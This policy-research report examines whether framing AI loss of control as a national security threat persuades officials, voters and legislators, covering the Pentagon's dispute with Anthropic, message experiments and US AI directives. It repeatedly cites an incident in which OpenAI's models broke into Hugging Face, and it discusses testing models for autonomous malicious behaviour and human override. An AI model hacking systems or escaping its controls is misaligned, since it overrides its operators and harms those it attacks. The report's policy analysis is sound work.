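The survey closed the day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion that OpenAI's models had carried out, so the results are probably less alarming than they would be now. Opinions may have shifted in either direction since then, as officials saw both that AI systems could escape their limits and that people could contain them.

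The survey is good evidence that many experienced people in national security take loss of control seriously. It can't show how common that view is among defense officials, so an advocate should not tell a senator that "the Pentagon" sees a one in three chance of losing control of AI.

### Why private concern and official policy differ

The difference may partly reflect who was surveyed, since people who work on AI risk will sound more worried than the department as a whole. Even these respondents were almost evenly divided between speed and safety, and they mentioned slow response more often than any other gap in American defenses against AI threats. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. An official can worry about losing control of AI and still support Hegseth's strategy, perhaps because he thinks China will take the risk anyway.

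Rank is another explanation. The survey gives equal weight to a congressional aide, a retired general and an academic, but the department's policy is set by a few political appointees, whom the president can replace if he disagrees with them. Respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", which suggests that some thought their superiors did not understand the problem, though those superiors might reply that specialists overstate the importance of their own field.

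Former officials can also speak more freely. The institute did not publish separate results for people still in government, although one of the survey's authors said many respondents were. Most of the officials who have publicly objected to the Pentagon's approach have been former ones. When Anthropic took the department to court in 2026, groups of former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They may have felt safer speaking after leaving office, or they may have disagreed with this administration, since many former officials served under other presidents. Separate survey results for current and former officials would partly settle this.

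Incentives probably discourage serving officials from raising the issue. Hegseth has told them to move faster, so anyone who asks for a delay is going against his instructions. Respondents also said that no process exists for turning a warning sign of lost control into a decision. The Harris brothers met the same problem when they began briefing officials in 2021. The institute observed in the press release that strong anonymous support for mandatory regulation had not led to broad public calls for it. That support came from the 42 people in the cybersecurity section, 93 percent of whom wanted some kind of standard, so the silence of everyone else is less surprising than the institute suggests.

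### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Advocates who hope to work with the Pentagon need to know whether it will accept safety conditions from a partner. Anthropic, which publicly campaigns for AI safety, tried to set some. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

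Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for this work. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the remaining restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

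The dispute is only a partial test of how the Pentagon would treat warnings about loss of control, because neither limit was directly about an AI system escaping human control. The ban on surveillance was meant to prevent misuse by the government. The ban on autonomous weapons came closer, because it was based on doubts about whether the model would behave as intended without supervision.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

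Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with it. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticizing official policy. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The main argument had been that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude once the military was using it, but the government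 backed away from that claim in court. Anthropic had no such access and could not see how the department was using the model. Lin set aside one of the designations and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the judge had given too little weight to the military's needs. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier may criticize the government or turn down its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The concern is fair. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a refusal like that during a battle could get people killed. But the Pentagon had a specialized version, and Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, so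 the company could not switch Claude off if a commander ignored them.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it had refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, citing an "active military conflict". At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI was a reason to consider Claude a risk. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

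AI safety researchers also warn that nobody fully understands how these models work or can predict what they will do. The government used that warning against Anthropic, which had raised it. The same reasoning would apply to the models that replaced Claude, since the government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The control that worried the Pentagon was a supplier's control over the military, and its remedy was a model with fewer restrictions.

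On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's decision protects Anthropic's business elsewhere.

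Michael said in September that the Pentagon, without waiting for the courts, had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other suppliers will have noticed. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a supply chain risk.

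A developer has little bargaining power when its competitors will accept the terms it rejects. Anthropic might have done better if other companies had insisted on the same limits, and employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting it. Among the people the institute surveyed, 56 percent wanted to ban lethal autonomy without human authorization, and 52 percent wanted to ban AI in mass surveillance. These small majorities suggest that Anthropic's position was an ordinary one among people who work on AI and national security.

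Congress could impose such limits on the Pentagon no matter which company the Pentagon buys from. Within a few months of the dispute, members introduced three bills that would write versions of Anthropic's restrictions into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower measure that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

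## Whether the national security message persuades the public and legislators

No large randomized experiment appears to have compared calling loss of control a national security threat with calling it an extinction risk, an accident or a failure by companies. The closest studies suggest that Republicans are a little more open to security wording than Democrats, and that a real incident may persuade doubters better than a prediction. They also suggest that mentioning a foreign rival can make people more eager to build military AI.

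Most Americans already say they are worried about loss of control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 84 percent agreed that the risk is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Democrats (87 percent) and Republicans (82 percent) hardly differed. Their conviction is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because people tend to agree with statements in polls and this statement came with no counterargument. Even so, agreement is already too high for any message to raise it much further.

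The bigger problem is that the public gives AI low priority. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Advocates mainly need a message that makes people care more about something they already believe.

### How to test a message

To know whether a message works, researchers need to know what people would have thought without it. They usually assign people at random to read different messages or none. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, so later differences between them should come from the messages.

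The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a typical message test, in this case about bias in AI. The institute, which studies communication on social issues, surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves. Some read a short message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions in random order, while a control group answered the questions without reading a message. The researchers checked that the groups were similar in age, income, party and other traits, then compared each message group's answers with the control group's.

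Suppose 60 percent of people who read a security message support mandatory testing of AI models, compared with 55 percent of the control group. The message has raised support by five points. To learn whether it works better than a message about extinction, the researchers need a third group that reads about extinction. Each group would need about 1,500 people to give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point effect, and about 1,500 Republicans to detect the same effect among Republicans alone.

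The result also depends on what researchers measure. A message may make people more worried about AI without changing which laws they support, perhaps because they already supported those laws. It may also win support for a law without changing anyone's vote, since a voter can agree with a candidate about AI but vote based on grocery prices. Effects can also fade, although about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an early test of essays about AI risk.

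Asking people whether a message changed their minds is less reliable. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks from AI, and 79 percent then reported being more concerned. Some may have said what they thought the researcher wanted to hear.

An ordinary poll can't show that a message works either, because it doesn't assign comparable groups to different wordings. The AI Policy Institute found that 59 percent of voters supported federal national security testing of the most capable models, while 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release. The words "national security" may not explain the 12-point gap, because the proposals also differed in other ways, and some people may have objected to the federal government doing the testing. The survey of national security practitioners has the same limitation,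 since it measured opinions and did not test messages.

The poll casts doubt on the common belief that advocates need to mention national security to win Republicans over. Republicans supported national security testing more than Democrats did, by 65 percent to 56 percent, but 72 percent of each party supported the safety version.

### The closest experiments on AI

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran the experiment nearest to the question, as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults in 2018. Their funders were the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation that also supports AI safety work. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. The others each read one of these short news articles:

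- A nationalist article urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article on the dangers of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

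Participants then gave their views on investing more in military AI and on cooperating with China. Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that reading it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article and the appeal to humanity had little effect.

But the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Even the control group had just read about an arms race with China, so the nationalist article added little. The articles also quoted different people, and Musk's name may explain why one warning about war worked better than another. None of the articles was about an AI system escaping human control, and the survey took place four years before ChatGPT came out.

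A more recent survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested a wider range of themes on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI risk. Respondents saw sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to national security, did modestly well overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

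This finding fits the idea that security wording appeals to conservatives, but a weapons message is usually about misuse, not loss of control. The method also only ranks messages against one another. Without a control group, it can't show how many minds each message changed, and even the lowest-ranked one might have changed many. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public.

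The Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports some of the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation during the trial.

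The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index compares the harms only with one another, so the extinction message may still have moved some people. The essay gives no score for a national security message. The trial suggests that people won't necessarily act on the harm they mention first. Job losses are often the first AI harm people mention in surveys, but they scored well below environmental harms in the trial.

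The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against critics who think talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing.

A description of an accident may persuade people who dismiss predictions. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played a script about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions as they listened. The script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as evidence that catastrophe was a real danger. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants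 had not heard about. Many were horrified, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The firm published no figures for this effect and had changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For example, it had added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. Still, a skeptic might reasonably be more impressed by a real incident than by a warning from someone who sells AI.

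In the first round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis. If voters in general think the same way, advocates may not have to convince them that AI could kill everyone or threatens the nation.

Blue Rose Research, a firm that advises Democrats, came closest to measuring votes. It combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and estimated how much each video raised support for the party. Populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. In one, the speaker promised that anyone who lost a job to AI would get a new one, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from the technology.

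This script also said AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure with "no credible empirical basis" according to *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. A message that tests well can still be false. Even an accurate message that helps Democrats win elections would be a poor way to recruit Republican legislators, which is one reason some advocates prefer to talk about security.

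### What happens when the message mentions a rival

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 American adults about weapons that use AI to operate autonomously. The Project is a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Thirty-nine percent of respondents supported developing such weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed the weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent, as Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Strong support roughly doubled, from 12 percent to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

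Despite that headline, Gallup describes the question as being about "other nations" in general, so the poll can't show what effect naming China would have. Gallup also didn't report assigning people at random to the two versions. But a 14-point rise is large for a single hypothetical presented without an argument. An advocate who warns that China might lose control of a powerful AI system could convince listeners both that the technology is dangerous and that the United States should build it first.

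People might respond differently to loss of control than to weapons, because an AI system that nobody can stop also endangers its owner. But an advocate would have to say so explicitly, since listeners may not think of it themselves.

Other polls show that responses depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a February 2026 Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, conducted for ITIF and reported in its *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), only 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. But 71 percent agreed that it should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to use them. In another survey, described in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74 percent wanted the United States to work toward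 an international treaty banning autonomous weapons, with a United Nations agency to enforce it. Fear of an enemy's weapons can apparently lead people to favor either building or banning them, depending on which option the poll offers.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation of AI companies even if it might give China the lead. In a similar survey a year earlier, most voters had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, more people considered Chinese leadership in AI the greater danger than considered rapid development at home the greater danger. The group concluded that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, although only a minority favored rapid development.

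An advocate who mentions China would do well to propose a specific remedy at the same time. In the Engagious focus groups, some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, also reports that Republican voters wanted Trump to negotiate with China about AI. That poll was for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. Nobody has tested whether a message about China still wins support for a treaty when opponents answer that China would cheat.

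Talking about China may also work less well outside the United States. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* examined how British people respond to arguments about depending on foreign technology, and summed up its finding as "The US Frame Motivates; the China Frame Polarises". British advocates who copy an American message about China could divide their audience.

### What climate campaigners learned

Researchers have studied security messages about climate change for much longer than those about AI. In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), Myers and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,100 Americans to read an article presenting climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make people hopeful. The national security article seemed to anger some people, especially those who already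 doubted or dismissed climate change. Campaigners had hoped that talking about security would win over these people, among others.

Myers and colleagues did not establish why some readers became angry. People who think a danger is exaggerated may resent an attempt to connect it to something they respect, such as the armed forces. The experiment measured readers' emotions after one article, and anger does not necessarily make someone more opposed to a policy.

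Later experiments varied the messenger. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), for example, compared climate change messages attributed to different sources, including military leaders. These experiments suggest that some conservatives are more willing to listen to a military or Republican source than to the usual climate advocates, though the effects tend to be modest. A campaigner who talks about national security may therefore be less persuasive than an officer who says much the same thing, which is a reason to recruit people like the retired general who helped introduce the practitioner survey.

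A security message may be less likely to backfire for AI than for climate change, because there are fewer committed doubters to provoke. Climate change had divided the parties for years when Myers and colleagues ran their experiment, and AI has not yet divided them as much. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were only a few points apart on most safety measures, and the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls. The risk of backfire could grow if one party comes to see AI safety as the other party's cause.

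### What seems to work with legislators

Persuading the public may not be enough to move Congress. The entrepreneur's essay that describes the Social Change Lab trial also cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while organized interests had much more. According to the essay, voters gain influence once an issue starts deciding elections. AI, which ranked 29th of 39 issues, was probably not doing that at the start of 2026.

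The best-known success with legislators is ControlAI's campaign in Britain. According to the same essay, a team of three used warnings about catastrophic risk to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The essay treats this as a success for the extinction message, even though it recommends other messages for the public. But the statement the parliamentarians backed also used the language of security, so the result could be due to either message, or more to persistence and well-run meetings than to wording.

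ControlAI had good reason to report its successes. We also can't tell from a count of signatures what the parliamentarians would have done after hearing a different message. Those who agreed to a meeting may already have been worried about AI. Signing a statement is also much less politically risky than voting against a party leader or opposing a large employer. Britain still had no dedicated AI law in December 2026.

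Many of the American officials whom the Harris brothers first briefed agreed about the risks but left them for another department to handle, so agreement alone didn't mean the briefings had succeeded. The brothers' later visits to congressional offices may have helped them write proposals that politicians liked, but they don't show that the security argument changed anyone's mind.

A message can also change as people pass it on. A legislator often hears about a briefing from an aide, who may shorten the argument to a sentence. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* describes using simulated staffers and journalists to see what remains of a message after several retellings. In one example, a specific complaint about AI companies' election spending becomes a vague call for more regulation. Simulated staffers are no substitute for real ones, and Safe to Say describes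 the method as a screening tool. But a warning about loss of control could be distorted in a similar way, with "We might build an AI that nobody can stop, and so might China" reaching a legislator as "China might beat us."

Advocacy groups could collect much better evidence than they have. A group planning to brief 200 congressional offices could choose at random which ones hear a security message and which hear about accidents or child safety. It could then count how many members in each group sponsor a bill or question a company at a hearing. Even 200 offices would reveal only large differences, but that would be better than relying on the briefers' memories.

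Legislators also hear security arguments from the technology industry, which has more money for lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that executives including Alexandr Wang, another co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, have argued for years that the United States is in an AI race with China and must win it. Officials who have heard this many times may take any new warning about AI and national security as another reason to hurry.

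In 2026, President Trump canceled the signing of an order on government testing of AI models a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Two weeks later he issued a weaker version, under which companies would volunteer their models for testing 30 days before release instead of 90.

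## What US presidential directives from 2024 to 2026 did with the idea

The testing order that Trump weakened in 2026 was one of three presidential directives on AI and national security issued in less than two years. In the first, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden told a civilian institute to test whether AI models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". This was the closest any of the three came to addressing loss of control. Trump repealed Biden's memorandum in June 2026, and his own two directives deal mainly with hackers and with making sure that the armed forces can rely on the AI they buy.

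### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, a year after his executive order on AI required it. In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports that officials took inspiration from early strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space. One of these, NSC-68 (1950), recommended a massive arms buildup against the Soviet Union.

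The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to have its security agencies use the most powerful models, and to help build international rules. Biden recognized that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent", and his definition of AI safety covered accidents and "unintended behavior" as well as misuse.

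He divided the testing between civilian and security agencies. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would run unclassified tests on frontier models before release, if the developers agreed. Within 180 days it was to try at least two models and find out whether they could:

- help people carry out cyberattacks
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- behave maliciously on their own
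- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities

Only the last two bear on loss of control. A model that can attack computers on its own has one of the abilities it would need to escape. A model that can build others like itself might contribute to the runaway process that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

But the wording was imprecise. If a criminal told a model to attack a hospital and left it running, the model would be acting maliciously on its own, yet this would be misuse. People can also lose control of a model that has no malice, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. Biden also required the institute to write guidance for developers on five topics, none of which was about a model escaping human control.

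Biden's directive gave the security agencies work mainly on misuse, a more familiar problem. The NSA would run classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks "if misused". The Department of Energy would test models for knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons, and several agencies would plan classified tests for chemical and biological ones. The directive made AI safety a national security matter but gave the question nearest to loss of control to a civilian standards agency.

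The institute had no power to stop a model's release. If it found that people could use a model to do serious harm, it would tell the developer and might recommend precautions. It would also report to the president at least once a year. A senior official told reporters that the memorandum was "a formal charter" for the institute, but the next president could easily cancel it. The first tests were due by April 22, 2025, three months after Biden left office.

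People worried about extreme risks from AI mostly welcomed the memorandum. In *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called it "a critical step" but said the government should replace voluntary commitments with compulsory ones. He also warned against "a purely competitive approach." He had reason to worry, since Biden had also written that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not adopt AI quickly enough.

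Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that better safety would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down", because officials hesitate to use systems they don't trust. This was a good way to promote safety to the Pentagon, and it may well be true of software that makes obvious mistakes. But it justified safety as a means to speed, so it gave officials no reason to do safety work if they thought they could move faster without it. Hegseth took much the same view as those officials in his January 2026 strategy.

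### Executive Order 14409 and Claude Mythos

Trump spent his first year back in office removing Biden's restrictions on AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic let only selected partners use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what the model might do to banks.

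For a few weeks the administration considered much stronger measures. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models in the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected. The order that Trump finally signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary procedure:

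1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, devise a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
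5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The law firm Ropes & Gray stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency would make the final decision, rather than a civilian body like the one that ran Biden's tests. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), another firm, Cooley, contrasted the secret benchmarking with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risks are public. One argument for secrecy is that a detailed public test could show attackers which techniques work. But secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to tell in advance whether its model will qualify, and it prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

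The NSA director's new power is limited because the designation creates no duty for the developer. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. But the government can pressure a company in other ways, and a developer deciding whether to volunteer would probably remember the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic that same month.

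CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models for national security risks before release. The main change was that more agencies could take part.

The order is useful against loss of control but incomplete. An AI system would probably need to be good at hacking to escape from a well-guarded laboratory, so a model that scores highly deserves close attention. But a test of ability can't show whether the model would hack anyone without being told to. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

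In another part of the order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This is sensible against criminals, but it assumes a person is behind the attack.

### NSPM-11 and control over the government's own AI

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, which repealed NSM-25 and its associated guidance. He told the security agencies to adopt AI faster, to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", and to buy from several suppliers so they would not depend on one.

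He also required every AI system they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House text defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does "and take corrective action as needed". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Together, the two definitions describe almost the opposite of loss of control, and an agency that applied them strictly could not use a system that people were unable to correct.

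The requirement covers only the AI that security agencies use. A company could train a model that nobody could stop and still break no rule in NSPM-11, unless an agency wanted to buy the model. The standard may also be hard for agencies to apply. Nobody can yet guarantee that the most capable models will pursue the objectives their developers choose, so an agency ordered to deploy them without delay will have to accept less than a guarantee. Whether that is safe depends on how the models are tested, and Trump gave the NSA and the intelligence director 120 days to propose standard testing methods.

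NSPM-11 is more specific about control by suppliers. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a developer discovered that a model in military use had begun to ignore instructions, the developer could warn the Pentagon but could not switch the model off itself. The military has good reason to want this rule, since a supplier that could shut down a system during a battle would itself be a danger. But the developer may understand the fault sooner than the officers using the model, and slow approval would leave the fault in place.

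As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year when national security requires it, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz both connect these terms with Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits. Horowitz asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies.

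The passage most useful to people worried about loss of control may be a short one in which Trump told agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, steerable and controllable, if Congress provides the money. Much of the work safety researchers want would fit this description. A program officer at a defense laboratory could cite the passage when asking for funds, without convincing anyone that AI might cause human extinction.

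The published text of NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as covering preparation for and recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in it. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may include instructions to agencies about incidents. The definition is about systems that perform worse than they should or leak data, so it fits a broken system better than one that works very well toward a goal nobody gave it.

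Experts disagreed about how much NSPM-11 changed US policy and in which direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Horowitz found "more continuity than change", because both presidents wanted fast adoption and held commanders responsible for how they used AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Michael Klare read Trump's two June directives as a turn toward caution after a year and a half of removing rules.

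They were partly answering different questions. The June directives are more cautious than Trump's earlier policy, because they bring in testing that he had shown little interest in, but less cautious than Biden's policy about the dangers of frontier models to the public. Horowitz is right about the military's own use of AI, but that was only one of NSM-25's three aims.

### The three directives compared

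| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2, 2026) | NSPM-11 (June 5, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse, accidents and theft. Tests cover hacking, weapons, models acting maliciously on their own, and models building other dangerous models | Hacking with AI, and theft of American technology | Unreliable or uncontrollable systems in government use, interference by suppliers or enemies, theft, unlawful surveillance |
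| Who tests | The civilian AI Safety Institute leads. The NSA tests for hacking and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | The Treasury, NSA and CISA design the process, and the NSA director decides which models qualify | The agencies that use the systems, with standard methods from the NSA and the intelligence director |
| What is classified | The security agencies' tests for hacking and weapons, and an annex | The benchmarking process | An annex, and testing methods where necessary |
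| What is voluntary | Companies' cooperation with testing | Everything asked of developers | Companies' help in securing their models. Contract terms bind those that sell to the agencies |

None of the three directives explains what the government would do if a test showed that a model could escape its developer's control. Biden's institute could give advice, and Trump's NSA director can apply a label. National security practitioners in the 2026 survey similarly complained that no process exists for turning such a warning into a decision.

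### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress set up a Pentagon committee to take a longer view of the problem. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Congress included a version of the committee, renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025.

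The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, which also includes the second-ranking officers of the armed services. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the committee's instructions. The committee must propose a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AGI, and forecast which technologies could lead to such AI. It must also consider how commanders could keep control of their missions when using it, including "the capability for humans to override" it. Two of the committee's six duties are about what America's adversaries might do with advanced AI.

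Human override of future AI is closer to the advocates' concern than anything in Trump's directives, and the committee's members are senior enough to act on it. The Deputy Secretary must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and publish its unclassified part. The committee then has eleven months to put its ideas into practice before the law that created it expires.

The committee may still achieve little. Congress provided no staff or budget, and required only that the committee meet every three months and produce the report. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who study AI law, warn that busy members might send subordinates who write something acceptable to Congress and leave the hard decisions for later. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the committee had been set up, although the legal deadline was April 1. The Pentagon did not have to announce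 the committee, so it may have been working without public notice.

The committee's purpose was already shifting. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on his plans. The letter, in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents the committee as important for competition with China. Pressure from a senator makes the Pentagon more likely to do the work, but also more likely to focus it on China.

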